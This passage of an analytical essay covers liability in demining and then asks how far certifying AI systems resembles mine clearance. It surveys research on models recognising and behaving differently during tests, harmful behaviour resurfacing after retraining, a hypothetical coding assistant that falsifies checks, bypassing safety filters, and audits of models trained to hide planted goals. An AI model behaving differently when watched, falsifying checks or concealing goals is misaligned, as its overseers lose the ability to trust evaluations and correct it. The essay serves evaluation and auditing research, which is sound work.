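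According to GICHD, the usual third-party insurance policy covers negligence during the contract work and is unlikely to cover claims that arise after the operator has handed over the site. Many liability policies also exclude war and terrorism in very broad terms, which could rule out claims for injuries from munitions left by a war. Professional indemnity insurance, which covers bad advice, normally excludes bodily injury. Product liability insurance applies after a product has changed hands. GICHD says operators can easily add it, but considers it less relevant to many of them.

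Even a suitable policy can lapse before a missed mine explodes. A "claims made" policy pays only if the claim arrives while the policy is in force. A "losses occurring" policy pays for an incident during the insured period, even if the victim sues years later. But if a deminer misses a mine in 2010 and it explodes in 2015, a losses occurring policy for 2010 would not cover the explosion. Liability insurance also pays only for negligence, so it would pay nothing to the victim of a mine that a careful operator missed.

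GICHD prefers that the state pay for any accident on land it has formally accepted, without anyone having to prove fault. France already does this for clearance by its public authorities. A 1966 law classes their demining as public works, for which the state is liable even without negligence, although a victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. GICHD argues that such a rule avoids complex disputes over negligence and is probably the most efficient approach.

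Making the state liable would make things easier for victims. But it would also give a poor or cautious government another reason to delay accepting land, and an operator that never has to pay might take less care. Croatia's rule deals with the second problem, because the state can pay the victim first and then recover the money from an operator at fault.

### The cases and their outcomes

Few cases test these rules. GICHD's researchers found no published common law decision on mines, unexploded ordnance or demining. They expected a court to award damages to a shepherd who took animals onto mined land because a certificate wrongly described it as clear. They thought a court would probably not compensate a neighbour who lost money on commercial buildings after relying on a certificate for paths on the adjoining land.

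One Bosnian case did concern certified land. On 6 February 2000, a mine killed Mustafa Šahman near the village of Vlasinje. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had run the clearance, and the company UNIPAK had supplied dog teams. Bosnia's mine action centre, BHMAC, had inspected the land and issued the clearance certificate. Šahman's family sued all three, accusing UNHCR and UNIPAK of missing the mine and BHMAC of inspecting the land negligently.

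The court excluded UNHCR, which had immunity, and UNIPAK from the case. In 2004 it ruled against BHMAC, which appealed and lost in June 2007, more than seven years after the death. BHMAC, which had certified the land, had to pay the family 43,700 convertible marks (about €22,000), plus interest and legal costs. The organisations that had searched the land did not have to pay. This outcome fits the IMAS position that the state is responsible after handover, although the family's claim rested on BHMAC's own negligence and not on an automatic transfer of liability.

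The better-known cases concern land that nobody had certified as clear. On 10 April 2000, a mine killed three children in the Debelo Brdo district of Sarajevo. A prosecutor charged the director of the mine action centre and the chief of civil protection with failing to have the minefield urgently marked. The charges carried up to twelve years in prison. The officials replied that the problem was too large to control and that somebody had stolen the warning signs.

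The court acquitted both. It found that the centre was short of signs and had borrowed some from UNHCR, that the minefield maps it had received were only 60% reliable, and that no international standard at the time explained how to place signs visibly and securely. The families could still have brought a civil claim, but as far as GICHD could establish, nobody did.

A month before the Sarajevo deaths, eight boys playing in the hills near Mitrovica, in Kosovo, found cluster munitions left from NATO's 1999 bombing. One boy threw a munition into the air, and the explosion killed Gadaf Behrami and blinded his younger brother. A French officer in KFOR, the NATO-led force in Kosovo, acknowledged that KFOR had known about the munitions for months but had not made them a high priority. KFOR marked the site the next day.

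The boys' father complained to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg that French troops had failed to mark or defuse the munitions. In *Agim Behrami and Bekir Behrami v France* (2007), the Court declared the case inadmissible by a majority. It reasoned in three steps:

1. The UN administration in Kosovo had taken over the supervision of demining from KFOR by October 1999 at the latest.
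2. That administration was part of the UN, so any failure to clear the site was attributable to the UN and not to France.
3. The UN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so the Court had no power to judge its conduct.

The UN had told the Court that its administration was not responsible either, because KFOR had never passed on the location of the munitions. The Court held that this did not shift the task back to KFOR, but it never decided whether anybody had been negligent. The family lost because no defendant within the Court's jurisdiction was responsible, much as happened with the Šahman family's claim against UNHCR.

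In Kenya, Maasai and Samburu herders claimed compensation from the British Ministry of Defence for deaths and injuries from unexploded munitions on military ranges. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kenyans to Be Paid for Military-Related Losses*, the British army had trained there since the Second World War, on land the herders also used for grazing. After mediation in July 2002, the ministry agreed to pay £4.5 million plus costs "on a limited liability basis", according to a minister's statement in Hansard (2002). The payment covered 228 claims and any others the herders' lawyers already knew about.

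The Kenyan newspaper Nation reports that Britain accepted 65% of the responsibility. A second group, of 1,044 claimants according to the South African Mail & Guardian, received less. By then it was clearer that much of the ordnance belonged to the Kenyan army, and it was very hard to tell whose munition had injured whom. The Kenyan settlement therefore depended on who had left the munitions behind, a question that does not arise when a victim sues over a faulty clearance certificate.

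### Did deminers reject 99.6% because they were liable?

A common explanation for the end of the 99.6% standard is that deminers rejected it because they were liable for the mines they missed. This seems plausible at first because the 1997 clause set a requirement for "the contractor", and commercial contracts could leave some risk with the operator after handover. A company that expected to pay for every missed mine would have little use for permission to miss four in a thousand.

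But an operator who feared liability would more naturally defend the tolerance. If the contract allows a few missed mines, the operator can argue that one mine does not prove a breach, whereas under full clearance every missed mine within the specified area and depth is a breach. At the 1999 meeting in Geneva, people defending the 99.6% standard argued that nobody could give an absolute guarantee. *What is liability?*, a much later opinion piece in the Kyiv Post, notes that some organisations refuse to use the phrase "mine clearance" and prefer "mine risk reduction". If they do so to avoid liability, they are trying to promise less.

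The 0.4% tolerance would have been a poor defence in most cases. In a field with fewer than 250 mines, missing one broke the 99.6% standard. In a larger minefield, the operator would have had to prove how many mines it originally held, which was rarely possible. Replacing the percentage with full clearance probably changed operators' legal position very little.

The timing does not support the liability explanation either. The first draft of the IMAS was ready in December 2000, before the Kenyan settlement and before any of the rulings for or against the Šahman and Behrami families. Operators may already have feared lawsuits, but the treaty committee's reports do not mention this as a reason for changing the standard. In 2011, GICHD still called liability "a relatively neglected area" and attributed the growing interest in it to new land release methods and more frequent contracting. Moorhouse's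 *Land Release Liability* appeared only in 2014 (*The Journal of ERW and Mine Action*, Volume 18, Issue 2).

Deminers have more immediate reasons to look for every mine. Smith's point about their own safety applies every working day, whatever the law or the contract requires. A missed mine can also damage an operator's reputation. In Afghanistan, the authorities lowered an operator's performance score after a missed mine, which could reduce its chances of getting money from a UN-run trust fund.

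Clearing land again can also be expensive. Under the Lebanese rule that GICHD described in 2011, an operator had to search 10,000 square metres around any item found within three months of completion. GICHD calculated that one deminer manually clears 15 to 20 square metres a day, so this search would take one deminer 500 to 670 working days, or a team of ten about two to three months. A duty to redo the work is a kind of liability, and counting it makes the explanation somewhat stronger. However, the Afghan and Lebanese examples come from accounts written ten years after the change, and do not show what operators were thinking in 1999.

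These motives explain why deminers did not work to 99.6%, but not why the people revising the standards removed the figure. The most likely reason is still that nobody could verify it.

The claim that liability ended the 99.6% standard is therefore weak. Liability may have made some operators more careful, and private discussions about it may not appear in the committee's reports. But there is no direct evidence that it caused the change, and operators worried about lawsuits had more reason to keep the tolerance than to give it up.

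## How far is an AI system like a minefield?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison between certifying AI systems and clearing mines. Articles that mention both tend to be about using AI to find mines. The comparison is therefore an argument, not an established literature. It depends on six premises, all of which hold fairly well for minefields:

1. Hazards can be counted.
2. Hazards stay where they are.
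3. Hazards do not react to inspection.
4. Each hazard does harm once.
5. Removal is complete.
6. The hazard exists whether or not anyone does the work.

If all six held for harmful behaviours in AI systems, certifiers could borrow the rules of demining almost unchanged.

### Counting harmful behaviours

Two auditors who test the same AI system may count different numbers of harmful behaviours, while deminers who dig up the same field will agree on how many mines it held.

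In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, for example, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) an existing language model on computer code with security holes. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it suggested expired medications. An auditor could count all the bad advice as one harmful behaviour, because it had one cause, or count each kind separately.

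Counting the causes of harmful answers inside a model does not settle how far it is like a minefield. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes experiments that amplified single features, which are patterns of activity inside a model. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, amplifying one feature raised the rate of harmful answers to as much as 62%. In a smaller model, amplifying any one of three features raised it above 30%.

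The unit used to count harmful behaviours can decide whether a system passes. Suppose an auditor lists ten harmful behaviours and the developer removes nine of them, a removal rate of 90%. The auditor could instead split each of those nine into thirty, one for each programming language the system uses, and leave the tenth whole. The developer would then have removed 270 of 271 behaviours, or 99.6%, from the same system.

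The failure rate per use avoids this problem, because testers count bad answers instead of behaviours. He and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions, and an automated judge rated 29.5% of the answers harmful. That figure depends on the choice of questions, much as the risk from a mine depends on where people walk.

### Systems that change after the test

Most mines stay where soldiers laid them, though floods can move them or bury them deeper. An AI system can change between testing and first use because developers update models and deployers add tools and new instructions.

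Changing the wording of a prompt can bring out a harmful behaviour. He and colleagues trained another model to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer, for example by claiming that a researcher at MIT had confirmed it. Without a hint, the model answered normally, though less accurately than before. A tester who never included hints would have found no cheating. Further training can also have side effects. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes how fine-tuning a model to show one behaviour can bring out another that nobody had targeted.

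The driverless taxi company Waymo struggled to make a fix last. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California restricted the company's freeway service after incidents in May 2026. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that the software changes constantly, so the company's past record may not describe its current cars.

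Certifying a fixed version would solve part of the problem. A trained model is a file that stays the same until somebody alters it, so it is more stable than a riverbank. But a fixed version also keeps its known faults, and a deployer can still connect it to new tools. The closest equivalent to adding tools is changing how land is used, as when a builder digs foundations in a field that deminers cleared for grazing.

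### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a mine, which works the same way whether a deminer or a farmer approaches it, a language model may respond differently to a tester than to a customer if it can distinguish between them.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), from LASR Labs and the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the records to twelve models and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. Because some questions worked better with some models, they used a fifth of the records to choose the best set of questions for each model.

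A model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

These scores measure what models can do when someone asks them directly. A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

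In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured the internal activity of six models whose files are publicly available. In every model, a simple measurement separated test questions from everyday ones with a score above 0.7, though differences in style and subject may account for some of this. The models rarely mentioned being in a test. An automated judge found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

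The evidence on whether recognising a test changes behaviour is mixed. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, researchers adjusted models' internal activity to make them more or less aware of a test. This significantly affected how safely the models behaved, but the effect differed between models. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the AI Security Institute in which models' remarks about being tested coincided with inflated safety results. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. It also cites a study by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

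Auditors cannot rely on a model to behave in tests as it does in real use just because it doesn't mention being tested. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to use type hints, which label the kind of data a program expects, more often in tests than in real use. After they suppressed every detectable mention of a test in the models' written reasoning, a gap between tests and real use remained, at 7% in one model and 65% in another. This is a problem for audits such as one by Anthropic, which took its main case studies from runs where the model did not mention a test. Models that often mention testing are also difficult to audit. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment, meaning how far it acts as its developers intend, because of its frequent remarks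 about testing.

There is good evidence that models can recognise tests, but weaker evidence about how often this distorts the results. A certifier still cannot assume that the distortion is small. Trevelyan's planted targets only had to be unrecognisable to the deminers, but an AI auditor also has to worry about whether the system recognises that it is being tested.

Farmers try to avoid mines, but some users of AI systems look for ways around the safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported in December 2025 that testers could still bypass the safeguards of every system they had tried, although the time needed to find a general method had risen from minutes to hours. A low failure rate in ordinary use is little protection against users who search for a flaw and share it.

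### One flaw in every copy

A mine left in a field can explode only once, but a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy and can do harm each time the conditions that trigger it occur. The coding assistant that falsified about five checks a day would falsify about ten if the deployer noticed after two days, and about 300 if the deployer noticed after two months. Limiting the number of flaws therefore does not limit the harm, which also depends on how often people use the system and how soon somebody notices.

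On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. Six days later, state regulators barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing this and an incident in San Francisco. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Shared flaws also have an advantage. A developer that finds one can correct or withdraw every copy of the system, whereas removing one mine leaves the others in the ground. This makes monitoring after release more valuable for AI systems than for cleared land.

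### Training that may only hide a behaviour

Developers often deal with a harmful behaviour by training the model further, but unlike a mine that has been blown up, the behaviour may come back.

He and colleagues tested this on their cheating model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. On questions the model answered correctly without a hint, they measured how often a hint made it switch to the wrong answer. It switched on 26.1% of the questions before they taught it to cheat and 70.3% afterwards. Retraining on 1,000 examples of correct reasoning despite a hint cut the rate to 5.9%, but further training on 2,000 examples of cheating raised it to 35.5%. In a separate test, training on 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning raised it from 5.9% to 11.1%.

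The researchers' own method, PEARL, lasted longer. It makes the model continue from answers that are already partway towards cheating, and rewards it for still reaching the correct answer. This cut the rate to 2.0%, which rose to 21.8% after training on cheating examples and to 4.1% after training on unrelated ones. But on a smaller model, ordinary retraining held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples, and unrelated training raised the ordinarily retrained model's rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%.

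These results do not prove that the cheating survived in a hidden form. A similar amount of cheating data had taken the original model to 70.3%, so the retrained model was harder to corrupt. Even the 11.1% was well below the model's 26.1% before anyone taught it to cheat.

Some of the relapse may also be a general effect of further training. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), harmless fine-tuning made models follow hints more often, whether or not researchers had trained them to stop. After subtracting the untreated Gemma model's increase, the researchers could not distinguish the treated versions' relapse from chance.

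Small chess models allow a cleaner comparison. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes models that had learned to keep the king safe before researchers trained the skill away. When training resumed without any answers for positions where the king was in check, these models recovered to between 0.81 and 0.91 on the study's measure of the skill within 12 training steps. The scores of models that had never learned the skill changed by less than 0.03. The removal must have left something behind, though a skill in a small chess model may not behave like a harmful habit in a large language model.

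How well a removal lasts depends on the method. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares models that had learned to refuse certain questions with models trained to forget the material. The first group recovered almost all of it within a few steps of retraining, while the second recovered less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise cites research that describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain. It also reports that models whose developers had kept dangerous material out of the original training data resisted 10,000 steps of later training on text about biological threats. Filtering the data in this way is closer to never laying the mine, but it is easier to filter out a body of knowledge than a habit such as falsifying checks, which may emerge without anyone putting it in the data.

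An AI developer therefore cannot assume that retraining has removed a behaviour. In the worst case, retraining only hides it, much like covering a shell with soil, as the developers of the Vietnamese site planned to do. Someone who later digs there could still set off the shell.

### A hazard that need not exist

In the Battambang model, a faster, less thorough method could be preferable because the mines were already in the ground. An AI developer usually creates the hazard and can prevent it by withholding the system.

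Driverless cars are an exception, because human drivers already injure people on the same streets. Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers, using the 271.3 million miles its cars drove with no one at the wheel up to June 2026. The cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, or 82% fewer. Their rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 95% lower.

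Waymo produced this comparison itself, and it acknowledges several limits:

- The figures cover surface streets but not freeways, where the cars entered construction zones.
- There are not yet enough miles to compare deaths separately.
- The figures combine many versions of the software.
- The human figure for injury crashes includes an allowance for the roughly one in three that nobody reports to the police.

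The last point does not change the conclusion. Without the allowance, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes.

An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, supports the company. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they do not publish their mileage, and it considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

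Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation study that makes much the same argument as the Battambang model. RAND projects that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths that human drivers cause. Reimer, however, told Sataua that the cars must be "magnitudes safer" if they are to expand.

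The case for early release depends on the cars replacing human drivers. A ride that replaces a bus journey, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, mostly adds risk. At Waymo's rates, injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than 5.6 miles for every mile of human driving they replaced (3.77 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 5.6).

Many AI systems do not replace an existing danger so directly. If a developer withholds a new coding assistant for three months, the assistant cannot falsify any hospital's dose check in that time. But faulty programs it would have repaired may keep calculating wrong doses, and some hospitals may turn to an untested rival assistant. A certifier who ignores these risks will be too strict.

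The benefits lost by delaying an AI system are still a weaker reason for haste than an uncleared minefield. Villagers near a minefield face the dangers of both waiting and a missed mine, whereas the people who gain from an AI system may not be the ones it harms. The benefits of an unreleased system are hard to measure, and its developer has a financial reason to overestimate them. A developer that wants to trade thoroughness for speed should therefore have to show what existing harm its system would reduce, as Waymo has tried to do.

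### Aircraft as an alternative comparison

The AI assurance specialists Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, apply methods from critical systems such as aircraft flight control to AI developers' safety frameworks. Aircraft are a better match for AI systems than minefields are in two respects. All aircraft of one model share its design flaws, and an aircraft can't carry passengers until it is certified. Bloomfield and Rushby also begin by asking what the system is, which is useful for a model whose tools and instructions can change.

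Aviation is less help with the other premises. Engineers design flight controls part by part and know what each part should do, whereas a language model's behaviour emerges from training. Flight controls also do not normally behave differently during a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars did, but engineers had programmed their software to detect emissions tests and fully limit the exhaust gases only then.

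### Which lessons carry over

| Practice in demining | What it assumes about hazards | Use for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the share of hazards missed | They can be counted, and removal is complete | None, unless everyone agrees how to count |
| Judging the whole from a random sample | They stay put and do not react to inspection | Only for a fixed version that behaves the same in tests |
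| Planting targets to measure the search | They do not react to inspection | Only if the planted behaviours are as hard to find as real ones |
| Treating few hazards as little harm | Each does harm once | None without a limit on use or quick detection |
| Passing responsibility on at handover | They stay put, and removal is complete | Only until somebody changes the system |
| Accepting more misses for faster work | They exist already | Only where the system reduces an existing harm |

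Other lessons still apply despite all six objections because they are about the people who search and the promises they make. A percentage for AI would be even harder to verify than the 99.6% standard if auditors cannot agree on what to count. Just as full clearance needs a stated area and depth, an AI certificate has to state which version, tools and uses the testers examined. Repeating a search with methods that miss the same things adds little, whether the searchers use metal detectors or test questions.

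Records matter too, as they did for the Type 72 mine. If auditors learn that a test misses a kind of behaviour, they need to know which certificates relied on that test.

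## What can testing show about harmful behaviour that was not found?

An auditor who tests an AI system and finds no failures can still set an upper bound on its failure rate. How low that bound can be depends mainly on the number of tests.

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n tests in a row all come out clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time, and say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is lower. When n is large, that value is approximately

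3 ÷ n

where 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. Trevelyan's planted targets in minefields rest on the same formula, with 90% confidence instead of 95%. So 600 clean tests show that the failure rate is below 0.5%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Failures in a billion uses at that limit | Time to run the tests |
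|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000,000 | 30 seconds |
| One in a million | 3 million | 1,000 | 8 hours |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 1 | Nearly a year |

The times assume that each test is a ten-second conversation and that testers run 1,000 copies of the system at once. If each test were a software job that took the system eight hours, running three million tests on 1,000 copies would take 2.7 years.

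Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in service process billions a day. At that volume, a model that had passed three million tests could still fail thousands of times a day.

The true failure rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a system has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is one in ten million, it will complete three million tests without a failure 74% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, the true rate has to be about one in 28 million. A single failure raises the limit from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the developer would need about 4.7 million tests to support the same claim.

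Another way to judge a clean record is to estimate how long it will last. Suppose every failure rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally likely before testing. After n clean tests, the chance that the next n uses would also be clean is then only about 50%. After three million clean tests, the chance that the next billion uses would all be clean is about 0.3%. A developer may have good reasons to start from a more optimistic assumption, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons rather than from the tests.

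### Where the calculation fails

The formula treats the tests as a random sample of real use. The hypothetical coding assistant falsifies a check in one job in 2,000. To rule out a rate that high, testers would need to draw about 6,000 jobs at random from a deployer's workload and find no falsified checks. Even six million tests would give them no information about this behaviour if they used only repairs the assistant can manage.

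Testers who suspected that impossible repairs led to the tampering could test only those. The assistant tampers with the check in one in twenty of them, so about 60 clean tests would rule out that rate. This takes a hundredth of the tests otherwise needed, but it works only if somebody guesses correctly which jobs are dangerous and knows how often they come up. Red-teamers find more failures in a similar way, but usually can't say how often those failures would occur in ordinary use.

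The tests must also be independent. Suppose a developer reaches three million tests by having a program reword each of 3,000 questions in 1,000 ways. If the system's behaviour depends on the question and hardly at all on the wording, the developer has in effect run only 3,000 tests, and the limit is one in 1,000 rather than one in a million.

The failure rate has to stay the same during and after testing, but it will differ if the system recognises tests and behaves better in them. Repairs also change the rate. If the last of three million tests finds a falsified check and the developer retrains the model, the 2,999,999 clean results apply to the old version. Running the same tests again proves little if the developer used them in the retraining, because the model may have learned only those cases.

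Finally, testing only counts the failures that are detected. Three million answers are too many for people to read, so testers use automated judges. If the judge misses half of all failures at random, the ceiling on the failure rate doubles to 6 ÷ n. If it cannot distinguish falsified checks from genuine ones, the tests cannot set a ceiling on the rate of falsified checks, however many are run.

Safety filters need a slightly different calculation, because a user can try more than once. Suppose a filter stops 99.6% of attempts to get harmful instructions out of a model. The chance that it stops 250 attempts in a row is

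0.996²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.37

so a user who makes 250 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. This again assumes that the attempts are independent. Someone who sends an identical request 250 times may get the same refusal every time, while someone who learns from each refusal, or copies a prompt that worked for somebody else, may need only a few tries. The company that runs the filter can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after five blocked requests, each account has only about a 2% chance of success, although a user with fifty accounts is back at 63%.

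### The limit that aviation ran into

Engineers met this problem in aircraft software decades ago. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) cites a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or more than 300,000 years on one computer.

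In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. Testing ten thousand copies at once would reduce that to 114 years, but the systems were so expensive that engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten.

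Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from past repairs. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target. Each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before, so finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

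Running several separately written programs and comparing their answers does not solve the problem either. Two programs that each fail once in 1,000 inputs will fail together once in a million only if their failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low rates. An AI developer who multiplies the failure rates of a model and the filter behind it also assumes independence. To check the combined rate, testers would have to run as many tests as they would for a single system.

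Littlewood and Strigini (1993) judged in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for critical software were often near or beyond the state of the art. They wrote that developers of software for the most critical roles usually did not rigorously demonstrate that it met its requirements. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood described the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

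*Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320. Regulators certified the aircraft anyway. The software may still have been very reliable, but tests could not show that it was. The paper recommends designing a system from the start so that engineers can validate it rigorously, which is hard to do with a trained language model.

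Developers can run large numbers of tests faster on chatbots than on aircraft software. Butler and Finelli calculated that testing takes far less time if a system rarely receives inputs in service but testers can run each one in a fraction of a second. They saw little use for this in flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs a second. AI developers can run thousands of copies of a chatbot side by side, so testing for an upper limit of one in a million on the failure rate is feasible for short conversations. It is harder to find the three million realistic prompts this requires and to judge the answers correctly.

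### Forecasting from smaller samples

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely the model was to fail. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produced a harmless answer in one test might produce a harmful one once in every 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measured this probability for each test prompt and used the riskiest prompts to predict the risk in a much larger set.

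Their method tracks how the risk rises towards the top of the ranking. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻³. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest in 10,000 will have an exponent of 2.25, or a probability of 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of about 2%. The researchers fitted this kind of curve to the ten riskiest prompts in each sample. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods, gives some reason to expect the pattern but does not guarantee it.

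In the main experiment, an AI model wrote prompts asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then measured the larger sets to check. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000.

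Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, because they make a developer overconfident. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been very far off.

For most of this work, the researchers calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of answers. In a smaller experiment with real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, their predictions of when the riskiest prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time. They also tested 100,000 sets of instructions that a deployer might write, to see whether any would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice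 questions. Where the sample contained no such case, the forecast probabilities were off by 0.14 on average, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 0.18.

These forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the sample. A developer who runs 1,000 tests before a billion uses has to forecast for a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but checking would require generating millions or billions of prompts. They assumed that real prompts resemble the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt to what the model does.

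A more basic difficulty is that the method needs some test prompts that come at least slightly close to producing the harmful behaviour. If the coding assistant falsified checks only when a job contained a particular file name, jobs without that name might show no sign of it, and the forecast would be wrong however carefully the researchers fitted the curve. The method could still be useful after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest, because a developer can then keep updating the forecast with real prompts.

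### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Some researchers try to estimate how likely a model is to produce a particular output, even one too rare to appear in a sample of practical size. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares several methods on very small models. Two versions of importance sampling did best. In both, the researcher searches for inputs that make the output more likely, tests those, and then corrects the estimate for having chosen them. The two versions' average errors were between 2.2 and 3.3 on the study's scale, compared with 6.5 to 6.9 for guessing the same value every time. Neither version was consistently better.

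Importance sampling is least reliable for the rarest outputs, where an auditor most needs it. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the search often finds no input that triggers these outputs, so the estimate falls to zero. An auditor could not distinguish this result from a true zero. By contrast, some methods that use the model's internal activity overestimate rare events, which causes false alarms and wastes the auditor's time.

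The 2026 paper proposes splitting a rare event into stages. A one-in-a-million output might be split into six stages, each passed by one in ten of the cases that reach it. Each rate can then be measured with a few hundred samples, and multiplying the six rates gives the output's probability. Errors multiply too, so if each estimate is 20% too low, the final figure is about a quarter of the true one. The method also needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to the harmful output, which is easier to define for a particular word than for a habit such as falsifying checks.

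### Planting behaviours for auditors to find

None of these methods measures how good the auditors are. To measure that, researchers train a model to misbehave in a known way and ask auditors to find the misbehaviour without telling them what it is, much like Trevelyan's planted targets. Marks and colleagues ran an early audit of this kind in 2025 on a model that secretly pursued high scores from its training process, and three of four teams found the hidden aim.

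Four teams and one model are too few to give a hit rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of 56 models. The researchers chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one in four copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the models learned the behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them, by one of two methods, not to reveal the behaviour when asked.

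The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target until it had written about 25,000 tokens (word fragments), and then had to submit ten guesses. The researchers counted an audit as successful if any of the ten guesses was right, and repeated each audit 16 times.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings of plain text, which the target continued outside its usual chat format. Tools that examined the target's internal activity did less well, and one meant to make the target more honest cut the success rate to 22.3%. It often led the target to falsely report faults, and the auditor wasted time on them.

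The way a behaviour got into the model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, most tools lowered the auditor's success rate, and none raised it by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which type best resembles a model that develops a harmful behaviour by accident, or therefore which success rate to apply to a real audit.

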